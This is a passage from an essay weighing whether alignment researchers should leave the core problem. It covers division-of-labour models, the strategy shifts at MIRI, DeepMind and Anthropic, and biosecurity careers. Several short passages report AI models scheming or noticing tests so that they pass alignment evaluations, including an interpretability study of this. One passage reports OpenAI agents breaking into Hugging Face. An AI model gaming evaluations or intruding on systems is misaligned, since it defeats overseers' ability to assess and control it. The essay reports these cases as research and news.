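best number on the core problem = (kN + ln p(core) − ln p(adjacent)) / 2k

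With N = 40 and k = 0.1, the optimum is 14.5, so 14 or 15 people should stay, for a total of 0.353. Any number from ten to twenty gives almost as good a result, but if everyone leaves, the total falls to 0.295. If all forty were on adjacent work, the first to return would add 0.0095 to the chance from the core problem and subtract only 0.0006 from the chance from adjacent work.

Well-meaning people can easily fail to reach this split. Suppose all forty start on the core problem. Anyone who moves will add 0.029 to the chance from adjacent work and take only 0.0002 from the core problem, so each of them has good reason to move. If they moved one at a time and kept count, they would stop after about 25 had left, but if they all decide in the same week, all forty will leave. They may then all notice that nobody is working on the core problem and all return, which is worse. A prominent organisation's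 pessimism could cause many people to leave at once, and one commenter on Wentworth's post thinks MIRI's pessimism did persuade many people that its whole line of research was doomed.

The forty researchers could avoid this by telling each other their plans, or even by drawing lots. If each left with a probability of 64%, without knowing what the others had done, the average total would be 0.351.

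Kitcher suggests that ambition can also spread researchers across methods. If whichever method succeeds earns a prize, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning, researchers using a less popular method have fewer rivals. In the example, four people would stay on the core problem and 36 would do adjacent work, for a total of 0.325. These selfish researchers do better than forty who all choose the more promising work, though not as well as a coordinated group. Researchers who stay on the core alignment problem probably gain less than this, since Benson-Tilsen expects people on the hardest problems to get less funding and recognition.

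### How much the model depends on its assumptions

The assumption that at most one method can work is clearly false here, since researchers might solve alignment and governments might also limit AGI, but correcting it makes little difference. If the two chances are independent, the best number of researchers to keep on the core problem falls from 14 or 15 to 13, and the total chance of success is 0.332, compared with 0.295 if everyone leaves.

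The size of the group matters more. With only ten researchers, the formula gives a negative number, which means all ten should do adjacent work, because they are too few to crowd it. With forty, at least one should stay with the core problem unless adjacent work is at least 55 times as promising. The example also ignores people outside the group who already do adjacent work. If there were twenty of them, 24 or 25 of the forty should stay with the core problem. A researcher therefore has more reason to stay if the field they are considering is already well staffed than if they would be among the first to join it.

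Kitcher also considers methods whose returns are small until enough people are working on them, then grow quickly, and finally level off. If the whole community is too small to get the most out of even one method, everyone should work on the more promising one. An extreme pessimist probably sees alignment this way and would think fifteen people were wasted on the core problem. With such returns, a single dissenter may also achieve too little to make an unpopular method worth trying, even where dividing the labour would be best. Kitcher points out that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole team at once.

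In the model, researchers are equally able, know each method's chance of success and would recognise a solution. Actual alignment researchers disagree widely about those chances and might not recognise a solution. They also differ in ability, so the fifteen who stay should be those with a comparative advantage in alignment, who may not be the most hopeful.

Other philosophers doubt that self-interest produces a good split. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page at the University of Pennsylvania, describes work in which Ryan Muldoon and a colleague slightly weakened two key assumptions in models like Kitcher's and found that the models behaved quite differently. They conclude that these models can't show that rewarding whoever makes a discovery first leads to the best division of labour. This undermines the hope that ambition will keep enough people on the core problem, but in the example,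 fifteen people staying is still better than none.

*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* argues that institutions can play a major part in dividing scientists well among methods, and that communities should plan whom they train and recruit because it is difficult in practice to move scientists from one method to another. A funder who wants fifteen people on the core problem might therefore do better to guarantee fifteen long-term posts than to hope the right number of discouraged researchers change their minds.

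## Organisations that changed direction

The head of an organisation can redirect a whole team at once, but a wrong decision then misdirects everyone on it. The best-known case of an alignment organisation changing direction is MIRI, which now campaigns to stop anyone from building AI smarter than people.

### How MIRI came to put policy first

MIRI had changed direction before. According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. When he looked into alignment, he decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the problem around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it made theoretical research its main work, under the name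 Agent Foundations.

One Agent Foundations problem, called "tiling", is to find the conditions under which an AI that can rewrite its own code or build a successor will preserve the properties that made it safe. The AI can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People face the same difficulty when they decide whether to trust an AI smarter than themselves.

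In 2017 MIRI switched its main effort to a more practical programme. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network until it performs well. This leaves the designers with little idea of how the network works. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find a different foundation for powerful AI, one that people could align. MIRI kept most of this research secret because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

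In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also argued that if research is going so slowly that AGI will arrive first, people do better to drop it and start something that might be ready in time.

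Soares's uncertainty limits what anyone else can conclude from the failure. One team tried one approach for about three years, and its leader couldn't tell whether the team, the approach or the problem was at fault. Outsiders knew even less, since they couldn't read most of the work. Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure. Abram Demski, a MIRI theorist, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed it significantly, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

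MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published the April Fool's post mentioned earlier, which announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises his position as the view that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of survival. On this scale, raising the chance from 1% to 2% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Log odds rise whenever the chance of survival rises, so using them doesn't change which project is best. But they make a small gain look like an achievement, which may help someone who would otherwise give up. The reply was written by someone who found the idea of dying with dignity depressing and expected it to make them less effective.

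In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He argued that alignment research is very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI could prevent it without anyone solving alignment first. MIRI had long thought such an agreement even less likely than a technical solution, because it would obviously be so difficult to enact and enforce. But in 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, which made an agreement seem more likely to succeed than research.

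Bourgon's evidence for this change was mostly that people were paying attention to AI risk. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and recommended them only because every other plan he knew of seemed worse.

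MIRI believed by 2020 that its alignment work was going too slowly, but it spent two years looking for another technical plan before turning to policy. Pessimism about alignment was therefore not enough to justify the move. MIRI also needed a reason to think that policy had become easier, and a researcher who wants to follow it would need to check whether that is still true. Her pessimism would not weaken the case for policy work, though, because policy lowers the risk from AI itself, as in the two-risk calculation.

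### Staff, money and output

MIRI now spends about as much as it did at the height of its research programme:

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The 2017 research programme |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | A book and a draft international agreement |
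| 2026 | $8 million (projected) | Expanding both teams |

MIRI's staff has changed more than its budget. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but became increasingly doubtful that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

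Demski wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision itself, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI had told him he would do better to continue his research than to switch, so he asked the public for donations and went back to the tiling problem.

Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications staff, wrote in its April 2024 newsletter that the new Technical Governance Team consisted of Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett and hoped to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. MIRI (2025) lists a research agenda, a draft treaty and a fuller draft international agreement among the team's output. The team also took part in the working groups for the European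 Union's code of practice on AI, and one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, was due to speak to a United Nations advisory board about verifying that countries keep their promises.

MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time staff by the end of 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. Its main project was their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. In 2026 MIRI started an AI news channel, AI StopWatch, and published a memo of Chinese statements supporting international coordination.

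MIRI's leaders didn't know whether the donors who had paid for mathematics would also pay for a campaign. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and warned that it might have to scale back if donors weren't interested. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target but more than any earlier fundraiser. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

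MIRI didn't lose its funding when it changed strategy, although other organisations can't count on a $10 million gift. It's much harder to tell whether the campaign works. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but they may have said so out of politeness. MIRI admits that it is too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, and that nobody knows how much of this interest will lead to action.

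### Objections to MIRI's move

Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage after that. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as finding scientifically sound measurements to base safety standards on. She also wanted to persuade government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, and expected this to achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

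MIRI dealt with the gap in skills mostly by hiring. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that Scher and Joe Collman joined the governance team after doing independent research, which in Scher's case covered why language models flatter their users and how they work internally. Their experience is useful for questions about monitoring chips or testing models. By the end of 2025 MIRI was also looking for people with policy experience. The Agent Foundations team had left, and largely different people did the policy work. A MIRI employee commenting on the 2025 fundraiser called the organisation "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose planks are all replaced. MIRI's history is therefore little evidence of whether an alignment theorist can retrain for policy.

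Critics in the same discussion raised other doubts about MIRI's fitness for advocacy. One thought that Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues respond to disagreement with anger and contempt, and that this would do more harm in a public campaign than in research. Another asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. The MIRI employee replied that the organisation makes unusual bets, each with a small chance of working, and that donors who want measurable results should give elsewhere. The employee considered Agent Foundations and the book clear successes, and thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

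That answer is candid, but it makes it hard to tell a bad strategy from a good one that has been unlucky. Alignment research has the same difficulty, and moving into policy hasn't removed it. Campaigners can count readers and meetings, and theorists can count papers, without knowing whether their work has reduced the risk.

A reader of the June 2024 announcement asked why MIRI, which wants a pause, would stop funding research that a pause would give people time to do. A MIRI employee answered that its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. He thought Agent Foundations did more good than harm, and he expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research. At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of its own alignment research. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the team's departure, but decided after talking to its members that they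 would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. That seems right if they can find one, but until they do, fewer people will be in a position to use the time a pause would provide.

Another objection is that people outside MIRI may take its loss of hope as proof that the approach cannot work, because MIRI pioneered this kind of theory. A commenter on the 2024 announcement estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The commenter wrote that physicists in the late nineteenth century searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the main ideas of special relativity, never gave up that assumption. The commenter feared that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from looking for a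 similar mistaken assumption in alignment.

The history of physics can't show that alignment contains such a mistake, but the small number of independent attempts is a good reason not to treat MIRI's verdict as final. That verdict is also easy to count more than once. If ten researchers leave because MIRI did, their departures and MIRI's together are evidence of only one judgement.

A MIRI employee who replied was sympathetic to most of this, and said that some of his colleagues were much more hopeful than Soares. He also said that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that people won't solve alignment in time. Another commenter warned that because MIRI relies so openly on that premise, it could lose its credibility if alignment appears to improve over the next few years, even if the improvement is superficial. In 2026, Anthropic's agents closed most of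 the gap on several safety benchmarks, which is the sort of result the commenter had in mind. MIRI answers that it should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

### How tractable AI policy looks in 2026

The agreement MIRI wants would need at least the consent of the United States and China and a reliable way to check that both are complying. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 10%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it. The chance of a working agreement would then be 2.5%. Raising China's figure to 60% would increase it to 3%, while raising the American figure to 20% would double it to 5%. With numbers like these, the greatest gains would come from persuading the US government.

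According to MIRI's memo, Chinese interest in global AI governance goes back to at least 2017. Stating interest is much easier for a government than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, but it gives diplomats a basis for negotiation. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

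Company leaders have moved further. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI progress as inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Anyone who rejected MIRI's plan in 2024 because they thought the industry would never accept a slower pace should now be less sure. But the companies made firm promises only about evaluators, and each has a reason to keep going until its rivals slow down too.

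President Donald Trump hasn't moved in the same direction. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies did sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. His term lasts until January 2029, and Hassabis forecasts AGI in 2028 or 2029, so anyone who shares that forecast can't safely wait for the next president.

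A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would get a halt only after a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to create broad agreement about the danger, and doubted that advocacy would make much difference by then. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a warning shot by most standards, and a voluntary accord is a weak response to it. The best reply to the commenter's doubt is in MIRI's announcement, which argues that laws and agreements take years to prepare, so somebody should have drafts ready before a worse accident. The draft agreement may still be useful for that reason, even if no government adopts it soon.

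The events of 2026 give some support to the claim that opinion can change quickly, but much less to the claim that a binding halt will follow. A researcher considering policy work doesn't have to count on a halt, because auditors will need to know what to measure and which results should worry them. In 2024, Thiergart wanted MIRI to work on questions like these, and an alignment researcher could probably contribute to them sooner than to treaty negotiations. Audits alone would reduce the risk less than a treaty would, particularly if companies can ignore the results.

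### DeepMind's smaller move

A research team can also conclude that it can't achieve its goal and choose a more achievable one. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, or translating an entire network into something people can understand. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, grew more pessimistic about this goal around the middle of 2024, according to MATS's profile of him. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he hoped instead to pick up perhaps 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and to fill the gaps with other methods.

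Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda presented in a talk in December 2025, explains why the team changed direction. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on the long, complicated behaviour of current models. It also had more to study, because models now show signs of scheming and of recognising when they are being tested.

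Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team spent a large part of 2024 studying. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each item will match a concept people can recognise. The team got better at making these combinations reproduce the original activity, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned much more by trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from a few understandable concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a given subject, but the team decided that this didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

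A project at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at noticing them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in that activity associated with noticing a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, and it worked even though nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model.

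The DeepMind team now starts most projects from what it calls a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for something people will need to do with AGI. It tries the simplest methods first. Projects that begin from curiosity get a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a proxy task to check what they have found. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The team claims that one more researcher will probably do more good on a practical problem than on complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't say that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

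Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the field has made plenty of progress in finding simple and accurate descriptions of parts of networks, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford University, adds that people built neural networks and can inspect them completely, so networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This comparison is encouraging about what is possible in principle, but not about meeting the deadline, since biologists have had centuries and still don't understand the brain.

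Other critics object to the new method. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, they will end up keeping whatever work improves the score, at the expense of understanding. Wentworth gives a similar account of how a field drifts toward easy problems. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks how a collection of small, useful results could add up to safe AGI. Full understanding might one day let researchers guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, but the author sees no comparable benefit from the practical approach.

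The disagreement depends largely on whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Nanda's team accepts that they may not. It gives the example of a lie detector that would score well on a benchmark but miss real deception, because it catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. The team proposes to keep checking whether each proxy task still tracks the real goal, but researchers can't fully check this until the more capable models exist. Proxy tasks would be a poor guide if AI went through the sharp left turn that Soares expects.

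*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, and a commenter on Gao's post was glad that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different things. If Kitcher is right about dividing scientific labour, the field loses little when one team changes direction, provided that others keep pursuing the ambitious goal. DeepMind's researchers also kept their tools, their colleagues and much of their subject, so they probably suffered only a small part of the pivot penalty. For our researcher, a move of this size is worth considering before a change of career, though it would be a poor choice if she thinks that all technical work will come too late.

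### Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic case

Anthropic described in advance how it would respond if alignment proved too hard, whereas MIRI and DeepMind's team decided what to do after their research had disappointed them. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic possibilities for how hard alignment might be. In the most pessimistic case, nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people. Anthropic said it would then collect evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop people from building dangerous AI. In a slightly better case, it would do roughly what MIRI does now and support a halt to AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety.

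A plan of this kind has an advantage, because people can think more clearly about failure before they are exhausted or have a great deal to lose. But Anthropic set no measurable threshold for concluding that alignment is intractable, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It also sells the systems it would have to ask governments to stop, so it would be risking its whole business. By comparison, MIRI risked some of its donations when it announced that its research had failed.

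Anthropic's actions since then are mixed evidence about whether it would carry out the plan. If AI progress were as unstoppable as Amodei claimed in 2025, sounding the alarm would achieve little. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's September essay is much closer to an alarm, and Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Ten days later it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

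None of this directly contradicts the 2023 plan, since Anthropic hasn't concluded that alignment is intractable. Its experiments with automated alignment research suggest it still expects progress. But without a threshold for the pessimistic case, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence falls short of it or Anthropic is reluctant to recognise it.

An individual researcher can copy Anthropic's idea and avoid this weakness. She could write down which results, by what date, would persuade her to leave the core problem and which would persuade her to stay. She could then ask a colleague with no stake in the decision to tell her, on that date, which set of results has occurred.

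## Moving into biosecurity

If the agreed results mean she should leave, biosecurity is one field to consider. Much of the work on catastrophic pandemics takes place outside laboratories. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defending people against any pathogen, combines protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The main piece of equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that such a mask filters out 99% of particles and lasts twenty years in storage. Researchers also sequence the genetic material in sewage or patient samples, hoping to spot a new pathogen before it spreads widely. Others work on prevention by building systems that let companies selling made-to-order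 DNA check for dangerous sequences, and by trying to get governments to require those checks.

### Cotra's argument for switching

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She still thought that a number of generalists (people good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done) should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She argued that biosecurity is much more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the risk. Such work is much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety, so her advice applies less to people who do technical research well.

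She thought the move would particularly suit engineers and physical scientists, and people who would like technical problems with quick feedback but aren't a good fit for machine-learning research. It might also suit people who are tired of not knowing whether their work on AI does any good. Our researcher has worked for six years without knowing, whereas someone who designs masks can test them by measuring how many particles get through.

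Cotra said that biosecurity is not her field and that she largely took the risk figures from Snyder-Beattie, so their opinions are far from independent. A commenter replied that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology, and that the people they had asked couldn't give a plausible scenario. Cotra gave the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that releasing them would be catastrophic between 10% and 80%. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* is more cautious about biology as a whole, putting the chance of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 100 at most.

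### How much more a person must achieve

On Cotra's figures, AI matters 7 to 30 times as much as biology (20% against 3% at the low end, 30% against 1% at the high end). To do as much good in biosecurity, a researcher who switches would have to solve 7 to 30 times as large a share of that problem as they would have solved of the AI problem.

The difference in headcount could supply much of this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Snyder-Beattie thinks fewer than 100 work full-time on worst-case biological risks, while *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* puts the number at about 160. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, one more person solves about 7 times as large a share of the problem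 in a field of 160 as in a field of 1,100, and 11 times as large a share in a field of 100.

Biosecurity has to make up the rest by being more tractable:

break-even tractability ratio = (AI risk / biological risk) × (people in biosecurity / people in AI safety)

| Risk from AI and from biology | How many times more AI matters | Break-even ratio with 160 people in biosecurity | Break-even ratio with 100 people |
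|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 30% and 1% | 30 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

In the middle row, doubling the effort on biosecurity has to solve 1.1 to 1.8 times as much of the problem as doubling the effort on AI safety would. Accounting for people who survive a pandemic but later die because of AI raises these ratios by 20% to 40%.

Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. If doubling the workforce achieved that, biosecurity would be five times as tractable as a problem where a doubling solves 10%, and switching would be worthwhile in every row of the table. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says fairly tractable measures could remove almost 95% of the risk, but it doesn't explain where this estimate comes from.

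Extra staff alone probably wouldn't halve the risk, because the plan also needs money, factories and a cooperative public. Money may be the easiest of these to get. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that philanthropists could stockpile respirators for 30 million essential workers for $300 million, if they cost $10 each. Whether people would wear them is less certain. Good masks existed during COVID-19 and didn't stop it. Snyder-Beattie answers that there were too few of them, and that people would be more careful with a deadlier disease, as they were with SARS in South Korea. That seems likely, but nobody has tested it on the scale his plan requires.

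The best evidence that biosecurity is tractable comes from mirror bacteria. Several laboratories saw creating them as an exciting goal, but after scientists discussed the danger, most of those who had wanted to build them turned against the idea. Snyder-Beattie had put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1–2%, and now puts it at perhaps 0.25%. If he is right, a small group removed about a percentage point of existential risk, which very few alignment researchers could claim. But both figures are one person's guesses, and persuading a few laboratories to give up an unfinished project is easier than equipping a whole country with masks.

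### What to count as biosecurity

The calculation depends on how people count the two fields. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its estimates for past years keep going up, and suggested that the current total may be 50–100% too low. If so, biosecurity is more neglected relative to AI safety than the table shows.

Counting money instead of people has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours estimates that US spending on biodefence has reached $27 billion a year, and cites a figure of $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. Most of this has little to do with extinction. 80,000 Hours' older report *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* tried to adjust for that and estimated the equivalent of about $1 billion a year of well-directed work. At $200,000 a worker, that would pay for 5,000 people, which is more than AI safety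 has, and the break-even ratio in the middle row would be 57 instead of 1.8.

For someone choosing a job, the number of people on a particular project is more useful than either total. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview, the mask project had about three full-time staff. Nobody worked full-time on how to supply and distribute propylene glycol, a chemical used in stage fog that also kills airborne microbes. Other parts of the field are more crowded. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts anonymously. One called protective equipment "absurdly neglected" but thought DNA screening had so many providers that they were competing acrimoniously. Another thought screening still offered plenty of opportunity because no government had yet made it compulsory. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science article listed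 in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

The size of the field she is leaving also matters. Cotra compares biosecurity with AI safety as a whole, but far fewer people work on the core problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only eight people at active groups in agent foundations, MIRI's old subject. In the earlier worked example, with fifty people on alignment and five hundred on pandemics, one more person did 125 times as much good in alignment. If 160 people work on pandemics instead of five hundred, this falls to 40 times. Our researcher would then have to be more than 97.5% sure that alignment is hopeless to prefer biosecurity, instead of 99.2%.

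That is still a demanding standard, but a researcher who has already decided to leave the core problem doesn't have to meet it. She is choosing between biosecurity and something like AI policy, and Cotra's comparison was meant for people making that choice. On the middle estimates, the two options are close enough that she can choose based on personal fit.

### Whether there are jobs

People who recruit for biosecurity say it lacks people more than ideas or money. One observer who has spoken to leading researchers reports that the field has a clear plan and funding but mainly lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a large project without much supervision. They don't need a background in biology. AI work seems to depend more on specialised skills such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy.

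This advice was for the next three to five such people who were undecided between the fields, and it may not hold for many more. If a hundred people moved from AI safety to a biosecurity field of 160, the break-even ratio in the middle row would rise from 1.8 to about 3.3. Those hundred would also have to find work. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* calls for people who will start organisations and take responsibility for gaps in the field, which doesn't mean there are vacancies for them.

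Young people who look for ordinary jobs have a harder time. One of them complains that experienced people advise students to skip further degrees and start projects, while the fellowships and nonprofits mostly choose people with doctorates or years of work behind them. Small organisations with urgent problems have little time to train anyone. A reply to this complaint gave the number of biosecurity roles that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board in 2025:

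| Experience asked for | Roles |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level or junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior or mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-career or senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 or more years) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

About half of the 287 roles were open to people with four years' experience or less, though applicants with far more experience may get them. The young applicant answered that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or forms for registering interest, and that it would be hard to find more than five or ten jobs that a young person without a doctorate could get. The board must also use a broad definition of biosecurity, since it listed more roles in a year than there are people working on the worst cases.

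Our researcher is better placed than a new graduate because her six years of work fall within the range given in 124 of the listings, although those employers may not count years spent on alignment. Snyder-Beattie says that half of his team have no background in biology and that he studied economics himself. He mentions Emma, a mechanical engineer who went into AI safety, briefly ran METR, and now works on the mask project. Her case shows that the move is possible, but she already had an engineering degree. A theorist without one would have more to learn and would probably do better in grantmaking or strategy research than in manufacturing. Snyder-Beattie's programme also offers grants to people changing career, which would cover some of the cost of retraining.

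An alignment theorist is used to listing every way a safety plan could fail and publishing the list. In biosecurity this habit could be dangerous, because a published list of ways to cause a pandemic might help somebody do it. Snyder-Beattie describes a safer method. His team wanted to know how bad an attack on agriculture could be, so it asked a researcher to assume that all crops had died and could never grow again, and to work out how many people could survive. The researcher found that the United States could feed its whole population for about 500 years on bacteria that eat natural gas. The team could then give agriculture a lower priority without collecting possible attacks or inventing weapons. An alignment theorist could plausibly do this kind of careful worst-case analysis well.

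### How AI changes biological risk

Someone who leaves AI safety for biosecurity will still have to think about AI, because AI models are becoming much better at biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and the latest AI models scored 55–61% without human help. Novices who could consult AI models scored 28%, which suggests they got much less out of the models than they could have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a wider set of computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

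AI has so far not clearly helped novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Pooling all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the results were compatible with anything from a modest harm to a 2.6-fold benefit.

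This is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, but less so about anyone else. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The participants therefore faced obstacles other than a lack of practical skill, and more accurate models could remove some of them. Trained biologists may also benefit more than novices because they are better at spotting bad answers.

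Experts disagree about how much this raises the risk. David Manheim, founder of a nonprofit that works on such risks, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the skill to make a biological weapon, and the fear is that AI will supply it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that a large-scale bioweapon incident could happen within the next year. The trial gives little reason to expect one that soon, but it can't rule it out.

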